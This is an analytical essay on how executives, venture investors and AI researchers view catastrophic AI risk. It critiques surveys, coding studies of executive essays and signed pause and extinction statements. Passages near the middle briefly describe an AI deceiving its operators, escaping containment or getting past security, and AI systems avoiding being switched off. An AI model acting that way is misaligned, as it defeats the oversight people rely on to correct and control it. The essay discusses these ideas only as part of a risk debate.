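Sonnenfeld polled executives again in mid-September 2026, at a closed meeting in Washington. Trump had said earlier that week that the danger of catastrophic harm from AI was a hoax, and 93% of those who responded said he was wrong. Eighty-eight percent wanted him to raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China's president, Xi Jinping, though about three quarters expected that he wouldn't push for shared limits. These figures come from jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*,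 an Indonesian article that relays a Wall Street Journal report. The article gives attendance only as "dozens". Many of the executives ran companies outside Silicon Valley, such as the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning.

The 42% and 93% figures, from surveys three years apart, are not comparable measures of concern among chief executives. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can still reject the word "hoax" in the later question. That question also named the president, so some of the 93% may have been expressing an opinion about him.

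Many of the executives were reluctant to speak openly because they feared contradicting the administration, and the anonymous poll let them express their concern together. One who did speak on the record, Chris Layden of the staffing company Kelly, said that the danger from AI and the risk of losing to China both needed serious attention. The executives' behavior is close to what Kuran's theory predicts, but the evidence comes from one gathering, and the opinion they were hiding was partly about Trump.

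Surveys of executives more often cover business risks than extinction. Harris Poll questioned 900 chief executives in 2026 for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, and 80% thought their own jobs would be at risk if AI brought no business gains by the end of the year, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI pressure grows*. In Singapore, 78% worried that AI agents could expose their companies to legal risk. Executives who fear for their jobs have a reason to adopt AI faster, whatever they think about extinction. Reporting that most chief executives "worry about AI risk" on the basis of such a survey would confuse worries about business with worries about extinction.

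### What venture investors mean by responsible AI

The same confusion is likely with the survey of venture capitalists that Fehlinger (2026) announced in *Pioneering VC Survey*. Working with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC, Reframe Venture, which works with venture funds on responsible investment, surveyed 56 investors between September 2025 and February 2026. It also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners. The organisers released the results in March 2026 at a New York event co-hosted by the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network.

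Over 90% of the 56 investors saw major investment opportunities in AI infrastructure that prioritises responsible design, such as systems that check a model's reliability and software that tracks how a company uses AI. Most (73%) believed that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years' experience.

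These answers are about where investors expect to make money. An investor can buy shares in a company that audits chatbots for banks because she expects banks to pay for audits, even if she doesn't think a chatbot will ever threaten anyone's life. A committed accelerationist could agree with every statement, since products spread faster when customers trust them.

In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, Oliver Nixon, who led the research, reports that 84% of the investors were concerned about AI's potential to disempower its human users. This result is much less about catastrophic risk than it sounds. Nixon is discussing human agency and what businesses need before they trust AI in their daily work, whereas the literature on catastrophe uses "disempowerment" to mean that humanity permanently loses control of its future. He also complains that non-profits focus on frontier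 risks and neglect practical guidance for companies that use AI.

Only 14% of the investors surveyed, about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. About half expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. If limited partners do ask about it, investors will have a financial reason to learn the subject, though probably only the parts they are asked about.

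With 56 respondents, one person's answer changes a result by almost two percentage points. The organisers had also spent months running workshops and events on responsible AI for investors, so their contacts probably included a higher proportion of supporters of responsible AI than the industry as a whole.

### Three per cent and twenty-five per cent

In one survey published in early 2026, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In another published around the same time, the median AI safety leader put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. Neither group is the same as technology elites, but people cite both numbers in arguments about what "experts" think, and the reasons the results differ apply to any poll of investors.

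The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and kept 4,260 completed surveys. The paper's 7.6% response rate matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, while 5.3% of those emailed finished it. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, more than a year and a half before the results appeared in March 2026.

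Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

That figure depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately. Together with existential risk, they make up at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Adding the vaguer categories "safety" and "advanced AI" would bring the total to at most 12%, which is still a minority but much more than 3%.

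A question about someone's single greatest worry also can't show how many people take a danger seriously. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% but worries most about fake videos would be counted under misinformation rather than in the 3%. Yet she would share the view of roughly 40% of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

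O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys like the one by AI Impacts, which they describe as an organisation focused on existential risk. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They have a point, since a person who has never thought about extinction will still give a number when asked for one. But their own question has the opposite problem, because it leaves out every worry except one.

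The 25% comes from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on threats to humanity's survival. They answered in February 2026 and agreed to make their responses public. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and nine people put the chance at 70% or more. The question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents thought extinction alone was much less likely than the two combined.

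People mostly choose to work on catastrophic risk because they think it is high, and that alone can produce a very large gap between their estimates and those of AI researchers in general. Suppose 500 of 10,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the other 9,500 put it at 1%. If one in ten of the worried researchers takes a job in AI safety, compared with one in a thousand of the rest, the safety field will have 50 worried people and about 10 others. A survey of the field would then give a median of 25%, while a survey of all 10,000 researchers would give a median of 1%.

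Voluntary participation distorts results in the same way. Suppose a survey invites all 10,000 researchers, 500 of whom are worried. If 10% of the worried and 5% of the rest reply, the sample contains 50 worried people and 475 others. The worried are then almost 10% of the sample, though they are only 5% of the researchers. The bias could also run in the other direction, if people who find the subject silly are more likely to reply.

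In a newer survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is compatible with the 3%, since a researcher can want to slow development because of jobs, misuse or several moderate worries at once. Opinion may also have changed since July 2024.

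Surveys of investors can be misleading because the results depend on which funds are sampled. A poll at a fund that invests in AI safety would find a lot of concern, while one at an accelerationist fund would find very little, and a journalist could truthfully report either result as what venture capitalists think.

### "Doomer" as a low-status label

Interviews can help explain why people don't say what they think, which survey percentages can't do. The journalist Jasmine Sun has talked at length, off the record, with researchers at frontier developers and has gone to the industry's parties and conferences. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a podcast interview recorded in June 2026, summarises her view that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. The label suggests a passive pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial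 Revolution. High status goes to founders who build something disruptive and boast about it, such as those of Mechanize, a company that advertises that it will automate all human labour.

Sun thinks the "doomer" label has two main effects. Young engineers choose where to work partly by what their peers admire, so some who might have worked on safety instead work on making models more capable. In Washington, the label works as an insult, and she argues that Andreessen and David Sacks, another technology investor, have tied AI safety to "woke" identity politics. She thinks technical safety research has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks themselves.

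In private, the researchers sounded less confident than the culture around them. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea and called it a scary time. They were thinking mainly of lost jobs, so their answers aren't evidence that they secretly feared extinction. Some did think AI might kill everyone, but they kept building it because they believed in the benefits, because they thought somebody else would build it anyway, or because they wanted a financial stake in whatever came next. The small investor's stake in the earlier example looked harmless because of the same assumption that somebody else would step in.

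If people lose jobs, friends or funding for being called doomers, they have the kind of motive for silence that Kuran described. But Sun's account is one journalist's impression, and nobody can check her off-the-record conversations. She talked more to researchers than to their employers. An investor who has never worried about AI risk would also avoid the label, so avoiding it doesn't show that someone is hiding concern. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI safety, has its own interest in why more people don't.

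### Whether arguments change minds

Status may explain what people are willing to say, but someone who warns executives about AI also hopes to convince them. Field tested whether arguments could do this in an experiment on AI experts, who differ from executives but have a similar professional interest in AI's success. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part.

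Each participant rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

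Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Field suggests this is because people have settled worldviews and may get defensive. That could be right, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With such small groups and the spread of opinion Field found, a simple comparison of two groups' final ratings would reliably detect only a difference of about a full point or more on the five-point scale, and very few articles change anyone's opinion that much in five minutes.

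The experts' starting opinions also did not divide neatly into two worldviews. Among them, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety were less concerned. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. But people already worried about AI have more reason to read about the subject, which would produce the same pattern even if reading persuaded nobody.

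An experiment on founders and investors would need to measure both the probability of catastrophe they give in private and what they are willing to sign. Researchers could draw names at random from a database, as Broockman and his co-authors did, and give one group a good argument for catastrophic risk and another an article about an unrelated AI topic. A third group could read the same argument with a well-known investor's name attached, to test whether the speaker matters. Researchers could tell a fourth group how many of their peers had said in an anonymous poll that they were worried. If the poll result changed what people would sign but not the probability they gave in private, it would support Kuran's and Granovetter's explanations over ordinary persuasion.

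Participants would first give a probability anonymously. They would then decide whether to sign a public statement, and how to divide real money between AI safety research and themselves. The researchers should repeat the questions six months later to see whether any change lasted.

Such a study is practical for founders. To detect an increase from 10% to 20% in the share who sign a statement, each group needs about 200 people. Four groups would need 800 people, which would take 5,000 invitations at the 16% response rate of 2017. The most influential venture partners number only a few dozen, which is too few for this method. They also talk to each other, so an argument given to one group would soon reach the rest. There are also too few heads of frontier developers, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to learn much by giving them different essays and comparing their responses.

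## What executives and investors have written over time

Venture partners and heads of frontier developers seldom answer surveys, but some of them publish long essays about AI. An old essay shows what its author was willing to say in public at the time, and readers can compare it with what the same person wrote later, when the incentives had changed.

### Scoring faith in technology

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed essays by what he calls the "AI executive elite". He listed 19 people in March 2025, including the chief executives and technology chiefs of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic), and the heads of divisions such as Google DeepMind. The list also includes the managing partners of Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures,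 which were among the ten largest venture firms and had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He added Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk because of their influence.

He then searched for book chapters, op-eds and blog posts of at least 750 words in which these people discussed the effects of AI or technology on society, and found 32 published since 2017. He kept the seven authors who had written the most, on the most separate dates, and chose two texts by each. The seven were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst.

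The "doctrine" in the title is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to society's problems. Pérez-Urbina coded each text sentence by sentence, and a sentence could have several codes. Twelve codes mark parts of the doctrine, such as the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress, and each has an opposite code for sentences that contradict that part. Ten more codes mark responses to worries about AI, such as admitting a risk, dismissing it as fear-mongering, or proposing a technical or non-technical remedy.

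He divided the number of times each code appeared by the length of the text, to get a rate per thousand words, and multiplied it by a weight of 1 or 2. Adding these up gives a total in favour of the doctrine, P, and a total against it, A. The two scores are:

- adherence = P − A
- balance = the smaller of P and A, divided by (P + A)

Adherence is positive when a text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0, when the whole text is on one side, to 0.5, when the two sides are equal.

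In the paper's worked example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that describe technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). The rates per thousand words are three and two, so these sentences add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points to P. Supportive responses to concerns add 2 more, so P is 10. Sentences that contradict the doctrine add 1 point to A and critical responses add 4, so A is 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5/15, or 0.33. The text favours the doctrine but includes a fair amount of opposing material.

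Neither score measures concern about catastrophic risk. Suppose a 1,000-word essay has one sentence admitting that AI could kill everyone and one proposing more research on how to control it. The admission counts one point against the doctrine and the technical remedy counts two points in favour, so adherence is +1, which indicates mild belief in techno-supremacy. If the second sentence proposed an international treaty instead, adherence would be −3, even though the essay would express the same concern about the risk.

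### A wide spread of views, and a common pattern

The typical text was moderately in favour of the doctrine and fairly one-sided, but the scores varied a lot. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most critical by a wide margin. Some texts presented both sides almost equally, including a 2022 book chapter that Taneja wrote with Kevin Maney. Pérez-Urbina also found a group he calls benign techno-optimists, who expect wonderful things from AI but think that laws and institutions have to steer it. His examples are Amodei's 2024 essay and a 2024 article by Suleyman. This variation is a good reason not to attribute a single view of AI to Silicon Valley.

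Ten of the 14 texts claimed both that technology will bring a far better world and that it is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Together, these claims make caution look harmful and pointless.

In 13 of the 14, the author admitted some risk and then managed it, justified it or explained it away. Pérez-Urbina regards this as a tactic in which the author wins the reader's trust by admitting the danger and then presents more technology as the natural remedy. His main example is the chapter by Taneja and Maney, which warns of the damage that "a biased or rogue artificial intelligence" could do. They argue that companies that avoid such harm will win in the market, and that investing for profit and investing for good are now the same.

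That argument is convenient for an investor, because if safety and profit never conflict, nobody has to choose between them. It doesn't show what Taneja would do if they did. But the 13 out of 14 is weak evidence about sincerity in general. Most people who raise a problem in an essay go on to say what should be done about it, and the 13 include the texts by Amodei and Suleyman that were most critical of the doctrine, so the pattern can't distinguish the most worried authors from the least worried.

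### Andreessen's two essays of 2023

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, was the only text that contained no admission of risk. It is the clearest statement of accelerationism by anyone who directs a large amount of capital. Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. One enemy he names is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He thinks this principle would have prevented nearly all progress since humans learned to use fire. Pérez-Urbina found more dismissals of other people's concerns in the manifesto than in any other text.

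Andreessen's earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, came out in June 2023, within weeks of the statement on extinction risk. It was also strongly and one-sidedly in favour of the doctrine. The two essays are a useful baseline for judging how much other writers have changed their views. But they can't show that Andreessen's own view will last, because they were published only four months apart and his incentives hardly changed in that time.

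A single scale with Andreessen at one end also leaves out many disagreements. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list questions on which people in AI disagree, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether anyone can steer a technology at all. Andreessen and Amodei, for example, disagree about universal basic income, which has no obvious connection to extinction.

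### The same authors, years or months apart

Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their second text than in their first, and four of those five also became more one-sided. These are the four pairs most relevant to concern about AI risk:

| Author | Earlier text | Later text | Change in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | Op-ed in the Financial Times, January 2020 | Company blog post on the Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Slightly critical to strongly in favour |
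| Khosla | Blog post, September 2017 | Essay on his firm's website, September 2024 | Neutral to strongly in favour |
| Amodei | Remarks at the UK's AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | Essay on his own website, October 2024 | Strongly critical to much less critical |
| Altman | Op-ed in The Washington Post, July 2024 | Essay on his own website, September 2024 | Moderately to extremely in favour |

In 2020, under the headline *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, Pichai wanted rules that would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In 2025 he wanted policy that dealt with risks "without stymying innovation". The second text was for a summit where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. A chief executive with business before the new administration had an obvious reason to emphasize opportunity too.

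But most of what Pichai asked for in 2020 falls under responsible AI. The change is evidence that he became less keen on regulation, or less willing to ask for it, but it is little evidence of whether he ever feared a catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues report the accusation that companies talk about extinction so they can call for regulation without accepting any on the products they already sell. The accusation doesn't fit Pichai's op-ed, because he asked for explainability and fairness, which are demands on existing products.

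Khosla's two essays are the most interesting for judging whether concern lasts. *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons*, from 2017, gave both sides about equal space. Seven years later, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* was lopsided in AI's favour. In between, his firm had invested in OpenAI. AI had also become far more capable, and someone impressed by the new systems might sincerely have become more hopeful. The scores can't separate these two explanations. It would help to know whether the later essay gives new reasons to think the old dangers are smaller or just spends fewer sentences on them.

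Amodei's scores probably changed more because of his subject than because of his opinions. In November 2023 he was explaining a safety policy to governments at a safety summit. His 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is about the good that AI could do. The two would have scored very differently even if he had written them in the same week.

### Whether the shift is real

Pérez-Urbina concludes that these leaders' views polarised after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that most of them became more enthusiastic about technology. He attributes this to technical breakthroughs, commercial rivalry, competition with China and Donald Trump's election. He also thinks that talk of safety had become so dominant by early 2023 that it provoked a backlash, with executives dismissing worries more openly.

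All of this is plausible, but 14 texts are too few to establish it. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would rise about 23% of the time. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before ChatGPT's release and one from after. Taneja's two texts came before it, and the other four authors' texts all came after.

Ten of the 14 texts in the corpus were also published after ChatGPT's release, so any group of texts picked out for being extreme will come mostly from that period. Pérez-Urbina points out that four of the five texts that did most to dismiss or deflect concerns were recent. But that is about what chance would produce, since five texts picked at random would include 3.6 recent ones on average.

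His rule for choosing texts also makes change hard to measure. He preferred two texts of different types, such as an op-ed and a blog post, when an author had written several. This gives a fuller picture of each author, but the audience and purpose change along with the date. He acknowledges that authors may be adapting to the occasion, especially when their two texts are close together in time.

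The scores also depend heavily on his judgment. He apparently coded every sentence himself, and he reports no check by a second reader. He also chose the weights. If every code in the first part of his worked example had a weight of 1, the codes would add 5 points instead of 8, and the same text's adherence score would fall from 5 to 2. Some of the rules are debatable too. For example, an author gets a point in favour of the doctrine for writing that critics fear extinction, but a point against it for fearing extinction herself. Pérez-Urbina openly describes the paper as a worried techno-optimist's criticism of the doctrine. He treats the scores as a way to find texts worth reading closely, which is a reasonable use.

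The larger gap is that 12 of the 19 people have no text in the corpus, including Musk, Demis Hassabis and Jensen Huang. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified, since Pérez-Urbina left out short posts and nearly all spoken material. Musk shares his views on AI mainly in those formats. The search also ended in March 2025, before Amodei's September 2026 essay in favour of slowing AI development.

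Three of the 19, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, didn't sign the pause letter of March 2023 but signed the statement on extinction risk two months later. They didn't endorse a pause, but they still said publicly that the danger was real. Pérez-Urbina takes the fact that 18 of the 19 didn't sign the pause letter as a sign that they disagreed with the concern about safety, but this evidence, which comes from outside the corpus, is misleading.

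### The reasons people give

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why people disagree, which a score for tone can't show. Their paper, *Why They Disagree*, first appeared in December 2025. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests talk for two or three hours at a time and include many technology executives as well as academics.

They split each argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and sorted the premises into five types: factual premises (how things are or were), forecasts (how things will be), causal premises (what leads to what), definitions (what a word covers), and evaluative premises (what is good or bad). The distinction matters because evidence can help settle disagreements about facts or causes, but people who want different things may have to bargain.

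Two language models extracted the arguments independently, and a third compared and merged the results. For each pair of opposing arguments, the models searched for premises that couldn't both be true. They then marked a difference as a "root" if it didn't depend on any of the others.

On extinction, the two sides mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. In the December 2025 version, causal premises made up about 37% of the root differences, forecasts about 27% and moral judgments about 1%. The newer version, with more episodes and newer models, reaches the same general conclusion. The two sides also contradicted each other most directly on extinction. The models classified 82% of the opposing pairs as incompatible, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships.

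The clearest example pairs the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven differences between them, of which three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards along the way
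- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop the ones that go wrong
- whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when a single failure could be final

The other four all depended on the first. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on how gradual progress will be, they would disagree little about whether safeguards can keep up.

Koçak and colleagues also compare Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to be lethal. This disagreement is of a different kind, because much of Andreessen's argument is about what should count as science. He says that claims about extinction can't be tested, which makes them closer to religion, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly.

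One of Yudkowsky's premises is that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures. Researchers can test for at least some of these abilities, so Andreessen's complaint that the claims can't be tested isn't entirely fair. The complaint is stronger against the further claim that such a system would kill everyone, because nobody can run that experiment. More evidence of deceptive behaviour might therefore worry LeCun, who expects there to be time to fix such problems, but not Andreessen. Koçak and colleagues concede that their categories don't properly separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence.

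Their method has other weak points. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against model-written summaries and could have missed errors in those summaries. Speakers also left their values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the models had to infer them, and the analysis may have missed some moral disagreements.

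Executives on the podcast were no more optimistic about AI's effects than academics were. They were somewhat less likely to be pessimistic and more likely to be neutral, though in the 2025 version this difference was only borderline statistically significant. The pattern is roughly what one would expect if executives had doubts but also had products to sell, or if they simply had fewer doubts, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about their private reasoning.

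People who disagree about facts rather than values can still be very hard to persuade, so evidence may not bring the two sides together soon. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured discussion and hardly converged. In Field's experiment, a short warning also barely changed AI experts' views.

The three questions that divide LeCun and Yampolskiy are a better test of a changed position than tone is. An investor who is no longer worried should be able to say which of the three he changed his mind about, and why. If he can't, his incentives become a more likely explanation for the change.

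### Altman's wording since 2015

Altman warned in February 2015 that AI could end humanity, and in May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

By July 2024 Sam Altman was emphasising a different danger. His Washington Post op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, was about whether democracies or authoritarian governments would lead in AI. A person can hold both worries, but fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down, while fear that a dictatorship will develop it first is a reason to hurry.

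Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* is about abundance and does not mention extinction. He writes that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". He sums up human history as thousands of years of discovery that led to people turning sand into computer chips and chips into AI.

Pérez-Urbina argues that this passage makes AI look like the natural result of all earlier progress, so that anyone who urges caution seems to oppose progress itself. He also thinks that words such as "can" and "may" do little to soften its confident tone. A more generous reader could take them as real hedges, since Altman says only that shared prosperity is possible.

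OpenAI's growth can't fully explain the change in wording, because ChatGPT had already made the company famous when Altman signed the extinction statement, and he already had plenty to protect. The larger change came in the 16 months after he signed, when Andreessen published his manifesto, the accelerationists became louder, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back. Kuran's theory would predict less talk of extinction in such a climate, even from someone whose private opinion hadn't changed.

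Altman may also have become less afraid, but if so, the 2024 essay doesn't explain why. If he had argued that progress was proving gradual, or that safeguards were working better than he had expected in 2015, others could have checked those claims. Leaving a danger out is much harder to check than denying it, and it also makes the subject easier to bring up again later.

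## Signed letters and company pledges

Essays are hard to compare because each author chooses the subject and wording. A signed letter has a fixed text, a date and a list of names, so anyone can later check what the signers did. But signing usually requires no sacrifice, and many signers have no power to do what the letter proposes.

### The two statements of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The pause would have affected only the few developers able to train such models.

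The Decoder reported that the business signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. None of them was then running a company that could train a successor to GPT-4. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who did run such companies, didn't sign, although three researchers at Hassabis's DeepMind did.

Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed a 22-word statement that, according to Fortune (2023), was hardly more nuanced. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". More than 300 people had signed it at publication, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Three other Anthropic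 co-founders, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

CIO Dive noted that nobody from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face signed the statement. Pixel Envy's blog post *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'*, which called the statement self-serving, noted that Meta and Musk were also missing. Musk had been warning about extinction for years, so we can infer little about his beliefs from his absence. People decline to sign statements for many reasons, including who else has signed.

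The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create "common knowledge", meaning that people who took the danger seriously would know how many others did too. In Granovetter's terms, a long public list of signatories reaches many people's thresholds at once. But the statement doesn't commit anyone to do anything, so a chief executive could sign it and then start training a larger model without breaking a promise.

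### Commitments for venture firms

Responsible Innovation Labs, the self-regulation effort that General Catalyst and other venture firms set up, published its voluntary AI commitments in November 2023. The commitments were about responsible AI rather than extinction. They fit the argument in a 2022 book chapter by General Catalyst's Hemant Taneja that companies which avoid doing harm will win in the market.

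The best-known reaction was Marc Andreessen's "Absolutely not", which Axios reported that December. His refusal is easier to interpret than the other firms' support, because he had already published two essays against this kind of caution. Refusing probably did him little harm, though, since either choice can help a venture firm find business. Founders who dislike outside interference may prefer a firm that refuses, while pension funds and large corporate customers may prefer one that signs.

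The other letters and statements in this section address developers, governments or the public, and none makes a specific demand on investors. As a result, there is no list of venture partners who promised to turn down a profitable stake in a frontier developer, and no such promise to check their investments against.

### From a ban to a request for tools

The Future of Life Institute made a more radical demand in October 2025. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people, until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports more than 800 signers at launch. According to the Center for AI Safety, the list later grew to more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders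 and public figures from the left and the right. Wozniak signed again, and so did Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, but Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the statement that required nothing of them but did not sign the two that would have stopped some of their work. This is consistent with their considering how much each demand would restrict their companies, but they may also have thought that a pause or a ban was a bad remedy for a real danger.

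*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, asks for more than the extinction statement but much less than a ban. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical tools and rules that pacing would need, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

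The statement had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list made that day includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Most signers were ordinary employees, but they also included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Neither Altman nor Hassabis appears among the executives at the top of the list.

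Altman supported the statement anyway. He told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic publicly endorsed it, Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely", and Meta declined to comment, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* and Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, while Meta employees couldn't be sure how their company would react. Google has many times more employees than Anthropic but supplied about a third as many signatures.

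Even so, 267 of the signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous. They must have seen some risk in giving their names, even though executives at their companies had signed. Kuran's theory predicts that other people agreed but did not sign at all, though the list can't show how many.

Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because officials had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Vague wording also helps to collect signatures, because people who want an immediate slowdown can sign a request for tools alongside people who hope nobody will ever use them.

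John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws similarly called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

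### What signers did afterwards

The best-known signers from 2023 have had time to act on their words or against them.

| Signer | What he signed in 2023 | What he did within about two years |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Pause letter | Launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023 to compete with OpenAI |
| Emad Mostaque | Pause letter | Stability AI kept releasing models; he resigned as its chief executive in March 2024 |
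| Steve Wozniak | Pause letter | Ran no AI company; signed the superintelligence statement after two and a half years |
| Jaan Tallinn | Pause letter | Continued to fund AI safety research |
| Sam Altman | Extinction statement | OpenAI released more capable models; his September 2024 essay did not mention extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Extinction statement | Warned Congress that AI could help create bioweapons; Anthropic adopted a policy on when to pause and trained more capable models |
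| Demis Hassabis | Extinction statement | Google DeepMind launched its Gemini models and published a safety framework |

Musk did not break the letter's terms by launching xAI in July 2023, though he did join the race the letter was meant to interrupt. Starting a competitor four months after asking for a pause looks hypocritical, but the letter called for a six-month pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November, after the six months would have ended, and it was weaker than GPT-4.

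Such conduct has several possible explanations. A signer may have changed his mind about the danger, but Musk was still saying in 2024 that AI could end humanity. Competition explains his conduct better. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, so he already had a reason to want other companies to stop while he caught up. He may also have believed that the world would be safer with his company in the race, as the founders of most frontier developers have said of their own companies.

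The other explanation is that the letter bound nobody. Suppose five developers are training large models, and four of them would stop if all the others did. The fifth refuses, so all five carry on. An outsider sees five companies training models and can't tell which four were willing to stop. When the laboratories ignored the pause letter in 2023, a signer who kept building may still have believed that everyone should stop together.

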